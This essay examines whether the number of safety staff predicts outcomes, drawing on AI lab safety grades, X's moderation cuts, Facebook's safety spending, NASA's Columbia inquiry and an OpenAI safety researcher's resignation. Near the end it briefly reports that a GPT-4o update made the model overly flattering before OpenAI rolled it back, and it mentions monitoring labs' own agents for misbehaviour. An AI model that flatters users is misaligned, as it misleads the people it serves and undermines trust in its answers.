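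The current-harms grades come closer to measuring outcomes, since they cover safety benchmarks and real incidents. Z.ai got a C− for current harms, better than Meta's D−. Z.ai was also the only company to answer the survey's question about the number of technical safety staff, reporting more than ten people who work on product safety. But Meta's products reach billions of people, so it has many more chances to cause harm and be sued for it. Reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety.

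Founders' concern about AI risk could also explain why companies with large safety teams get good grades. Founders who worry about AI risk probably hire more safety researchers, but they probably also publish more and answer more surveys, and answering the survey used for the grades is itself an indicator. Their companies might have scored as well with half the researchers. Separating these explanations would require data on many more companies, or several years of staff counts for the same ones.

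### Twitter after the takeover

Social media companies have employed far more safety staff than AI labs, and one of them, Twitter (now X), suddenly cut its safety staff after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, gives figures supplied by the platform's owner, X Corp. B&T's *eSafety Commissioner Slams Twitter/X For Creating “Perfect Storm” For Online Hate* reports the change in response time.

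| Measure | Change after October 2022 |
|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff worldwide | Down by a third |
| Safety engineers | Down by 80% |
| Moderators the company employs directly | Down by more than half |
| Public policy staff worldwide | Down by almost 80% |
| Time taken to respond to reports of hateful tweets | Up by 20% |

With a third fewer people and the same number of reports, each person would have had 50% more work. Responses slowed by less than 50%, perhaps because the deepest cuts were to engineers, who build detection tools and do not usually answer reports. Losing engineers may do more damage later, as abusive users learn to evade tools that fewer people maintain.

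Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner, said the cuts "coincided" with slower responses, but the figures do not show that the cuts caused them. X had also let thousands of banned users return, including some banned for hate. Their return could have led to more reports, and so longer waits, even with a full staff. Response times at a rival platform over the same months would have helped to separate the two causes. Response times also do not show whether the moderators made the right decisions or how much hate users saw.

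For work such as responding to user reports, the total number of safety staff is a better guide to outcomes than their share of the workforce. X cut other departments too, so safety's share of staff could have risen even as users waited longer for a response. This also applies to abuse reports at an AI lab, but less well to alignment research, where a cut might not affect any statistic until a later model misbehaved.

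### Facebook's 40,000 people

*Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021), published by Facebook (now Meta), reports that the company had 40,000 people working on safety and security, up from 10,000 in 2016, and had spent more than $13 billion on this work since 2016.

On an October 2021 earnings call, transcribed by Rev (2021), Mark Zuckerberg said the company was on track to spend more than $5 billion on safety and security that year. He believed this was more than any other tech company spent, "even adjusted for scale". Meta reported revenue of $117.9 billion for 2021, of which $5 billion was about 4.2%.

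Meta's safety headcount of 40,000 included outside contractors who moderated content, according to *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021). Dividing it by Meta's 71,970 employees at the end of 2021 (Subscription Insider, *Meta Stock Takes a Dive After Lackluster Q4 and Full Year 2021*) gives 56%, which is therefore not the share of employees who worked on safety. Wagner also gives an earlier count of over 35,000 in October 2019, so the safety workforce grew by at most 14% in almost two years, while revenue grew by 37% in 2021 alone.

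Critics objected mainly that the total hid an uneven split between countries. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, included a 2020 summary showing that 84% of the company's efforts against misinformation went to the United States. TIME reports that, in one document, the United States received 87% of the budget for time spent classifying misinformation, although North Americans were only 10% of daily users. On TIME's numbers, each American user got at least 60 times as much of that time as a user elsewhere. A Facebook spokesperson replied that the company had made progress, with native speakers reviewing content in over 70 languages.

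Haugen also disputed how Facebook measured its results. She told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill (2021) that Facebook's 97% figure for hate speech was the share of removed posts that its software had found. On the numbers she had seen, Facebook removed 3% to 5% of all hate speech. Both figures can be correct if, for example, users published 2,500 hateful posts and Facebook removed 100 of them, 97 of which its software had found. The two figures would then be 97% and 4%.

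Facebook's own progress report has a related weakness. With four times as many staff, the company was removing 15 times as much hate speech as when it first published figures in 2017. But removals can rise because detection improves or because there is more hate speech to find, and the figure does not show how much remained.

Haugen had repeatedly warned managers that critical teams were understaffed. She told the committee that it didn't matter if Facebook spent $14 billion a year on safety, because the question was whether it should be spending $25 billion or more. She appears to have mistaken roughly five years of spending for one, but her argument does not depend on the exact sum. Some people likewise think that whether an AI lab's safety effort is sufficient matters more than its absolute or proportional size.

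None of this shows that the extra staff achieved little, because Facebook might have been much worse without them and nobody can observe what would have happened. The leaked documents also came from a critic who chose what to copy. AI labs may need fewer people than Facebook for each new country, because one model can check conversations in many languages. But they could still focus too narrowly, for example by spending most of a large safety budget on filtering customers' chats and very little on monitoring their own agents.

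### NASA's safety organisation

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch and damaged the heat shield. The official inquiry examined NASA's organisation as closely as the physical cause, so its findings are useful evidence on whether safety staff need more resources or more power.

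After the Challenger disaster of 1986, an inquiry described a "silent safety" system at NASA, in which budget cuts had left safety offices short of staff, money, independence and authority. NASA was supposed to have fixed this, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation. Instead, it found that the shuttle programme's safety culture was struggling to preserve what remained of a once robust system.

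The Columbia accident board's statement of organisational causes, quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, lists years of resource constraints alongside schedule pressure and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as an operational one. Board member John Logsdon told PBS that cuts in the 1990s had reduced the shuttle programme's budget and workforce by 40% each, leaving too little margin. These figures cover the whole programme. If the number of safety staff also fell by 40%, their share of the workforce stayed the same while the margin shrank.

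Its main organisational remedies, however, concerned authority. The chairman, Hal Gehman, said the organisational cause was the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances", the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported. The executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, describes a safer organisation as one with an independent technical authority. That body would have complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and over waivers, which allow a flight to go ahead without meeting a requirement. A separate safety organisation would have line authority, so it could give orders as well as advice.

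Hiring more safety engineers may not change outcomes if the manager who has to meet a launch date also decides on waivers, because that manager can still overrule all their warnings. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found similar weaknesses at AI labs. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

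An accident inquiry is limited as evidence because it studies an organisation that has already failed. The board could not compare NASA with a similar agency that had independent safety staff and the same budget cuts. NASA also flew many successful missions between the two disasters. Hindsight makes the ignored warnings easier to pick out.

The shuttle programme was also shrinking, whereas frontier labs are growing quickly and can add safety staff without taking them from other work. NASA knew about foam strikes from earlier flights, but a lab's safety staff may have to argue for delaying a model because of a failure nobody has seen yet. They would probably need more authority to do that than NASA's engineers needed.

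### Robinson's case for redundancy

A recent complaint about OpenAI also concerns how the company works more than how many safety staff it has. David Robinson led transparency work on its safety team and left after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches and summarises his 3 October 2026 essay in The Atlantic. In it, he argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that rushing from launch to launch leaves OpenAI too little room for care.

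Robinson's model of a careful organisation is a nuclear power plant (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI, by contrast, "has thrived by trial and error" (as quoted in Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). Robinson wants releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, which does not address whether launches leave enough time.

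Redundancy means having several safeguards, so that one can fail without causing a disaster. Suppose three checks on a new model each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If the checks fail independently, only one dangerous fault in 1,000 will get past all three. If one team runs all three against the same deadline, the checks may tend to miss the same faults, and close to one in ten could get through, even with the same number of safety staff.

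OpenAI's answers to the Safety Index survey give Robinson some support. For the release OpenAI described, outside testers finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Their work could serve as a second check before the public release, but it came too late to protect against misbehavior on OpenAI's own systems.

The same survey describes a case where trial and error worked. OpenAI found that an update had made its GPT-4o model overly flattering, and it restored the earlier version worldwide. Trial and error is reasonable when a company can undo its mistakes. Robinson's comparison matters most for irreversible failures, such as the theft of a model's weights.

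Labs would find it harder than nuclear engineers to design safeguards that fail independently, because they replace their models every few months and do not know all the ways a new one could fail. Nuclear engineers have decades of operating records and a good understanding of how a reactor can fail. Robinson is one former employee judging one company, and his experience cannot show how much harm slower launches would prevent. A clean record would not show that launches are safe either, since a company whose launches each carried a 5% chance of disaster would still get through 12 of them safely 54% of the time.
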